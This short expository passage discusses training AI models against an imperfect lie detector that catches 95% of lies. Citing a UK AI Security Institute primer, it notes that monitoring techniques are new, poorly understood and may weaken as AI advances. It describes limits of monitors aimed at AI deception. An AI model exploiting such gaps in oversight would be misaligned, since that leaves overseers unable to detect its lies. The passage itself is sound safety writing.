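Where better evidence isn't available, developers may have to train on imperfect evidence, and a detector that catches 95% of lies can be better than none. Nobody can yet say in general when this is safe. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.
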